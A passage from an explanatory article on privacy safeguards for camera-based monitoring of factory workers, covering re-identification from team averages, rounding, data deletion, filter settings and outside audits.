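No report ever contained that figure, but a manager with a calculator and the absence list now has it.

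The estimate depends heavily on the nine keeping their usual pace. If they normally average 59 seconds and had a good day, the absent worker's time is 600 − 531 = 69 seconds. A one-second error in the nine's average changes the individual estimate by nine seconds. The manager might therefore blame the wrong person, which is hardly better for the worker. Over many absences, the estimate would become more reliable because the good and bad days would largely cancel out.

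A minimum group size doesn't solve this problem. A rule against reporting on fewer than five people would allow both averages, since one covers ten people and the other nine. Rounding works better. If the system rounds to the nearest five seconds, both days show 60, and the true averages could be anywhere from 57.5 to 62.5. The absent worker's time could then be as low as:

10 × 57.5 − 9 × 62.5 = 12.5 seconds

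or as high as:

10 × 62.5 − 9 × 57.5 = 107.5 seconds

Rounded team figures tell the manager almost nothing about one person, but they also hide improvements of two or three seconds, which matter on a line with one-minute cycles. A factory that needs that precision could instead leave out days when anyone is absent, or publish only monthly figures. It also has to keep other reports from revealing the hidden detail. Rounding is pointless if, for example, a second dashboard shows the same team by station.

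### Deleting early

Deletion limits how much data anyone can combine with rosters, phones or old recordings, and protects workers against uses that nobody has thought of yet. But it can't protect them while the data exist, and Nair and colleagues needed only 10 seconds of movement to identify most players. It also can't reverse a decision a manager has already made.

If a factory deletes everything, engineers can't compare a workstation before and after a change, and a worker who disputes a score loses the recording that might prove the parts arrived late. The seat factory avoids most of the first problem by keeping only a count per station. The second problem disappears if the factory doesn't score individuals. If it does, it could give each worker a short period to object and save the relevant recording.

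The deletion rule also has to cover the vendor's copies, but deleting video does not undo any software training the vendor has already done with it.

### Who can switch off the filter?

The woodworking partner in the 2025 trials suggested that companies should be able to choose between two settings. A high-assurance mode would hide more in sensitive situations but lose some accuracy, while a standard mode would favour performance where the risk is lower. This is technically sensible, since people in a small team are easier to recognise and need a stronger filter.

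But an employer that can switch modes can also choose the weaker one after workers agree to the stronger one. Once images leave the camera unfiltered, nobody can take back the copies. Workers would be in much the same position as the tailors near Delhi, who could not check whether Egolab really blurred faces.

Workers can check physical safeguards more easily than software ones. Anyone on the line can see that a camera points at the belt or that a shutter is closed, but not whether a software filter is running or a depth camera is also saving colour images. If a physical and a software measure hide about the same amount, the physical one is therefore usually better.

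The ergonomics company proposed showing the filtered video live on a screen at the workstation. This would help operators understand what the server receives, but the system could still store the original video. Partners in all three cases also wanted outside checks, for example by universities, trade unions or standards bodies. An outside expert could compare the stored files with what the company promised, look for a second video stream and test whether the system records mode changes in a log that managers can't edit. A one-time certificate would not be enough, because later updates can change the system.

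The original images would be safest if they never left a sealed part of the camera's processor, known as a trusted execution environment. In their 2026 study, De Coninck and colleagues propose running the obfuscator there as future work. Until such cameras are available, workers have to trust whoever has the password to the settings.
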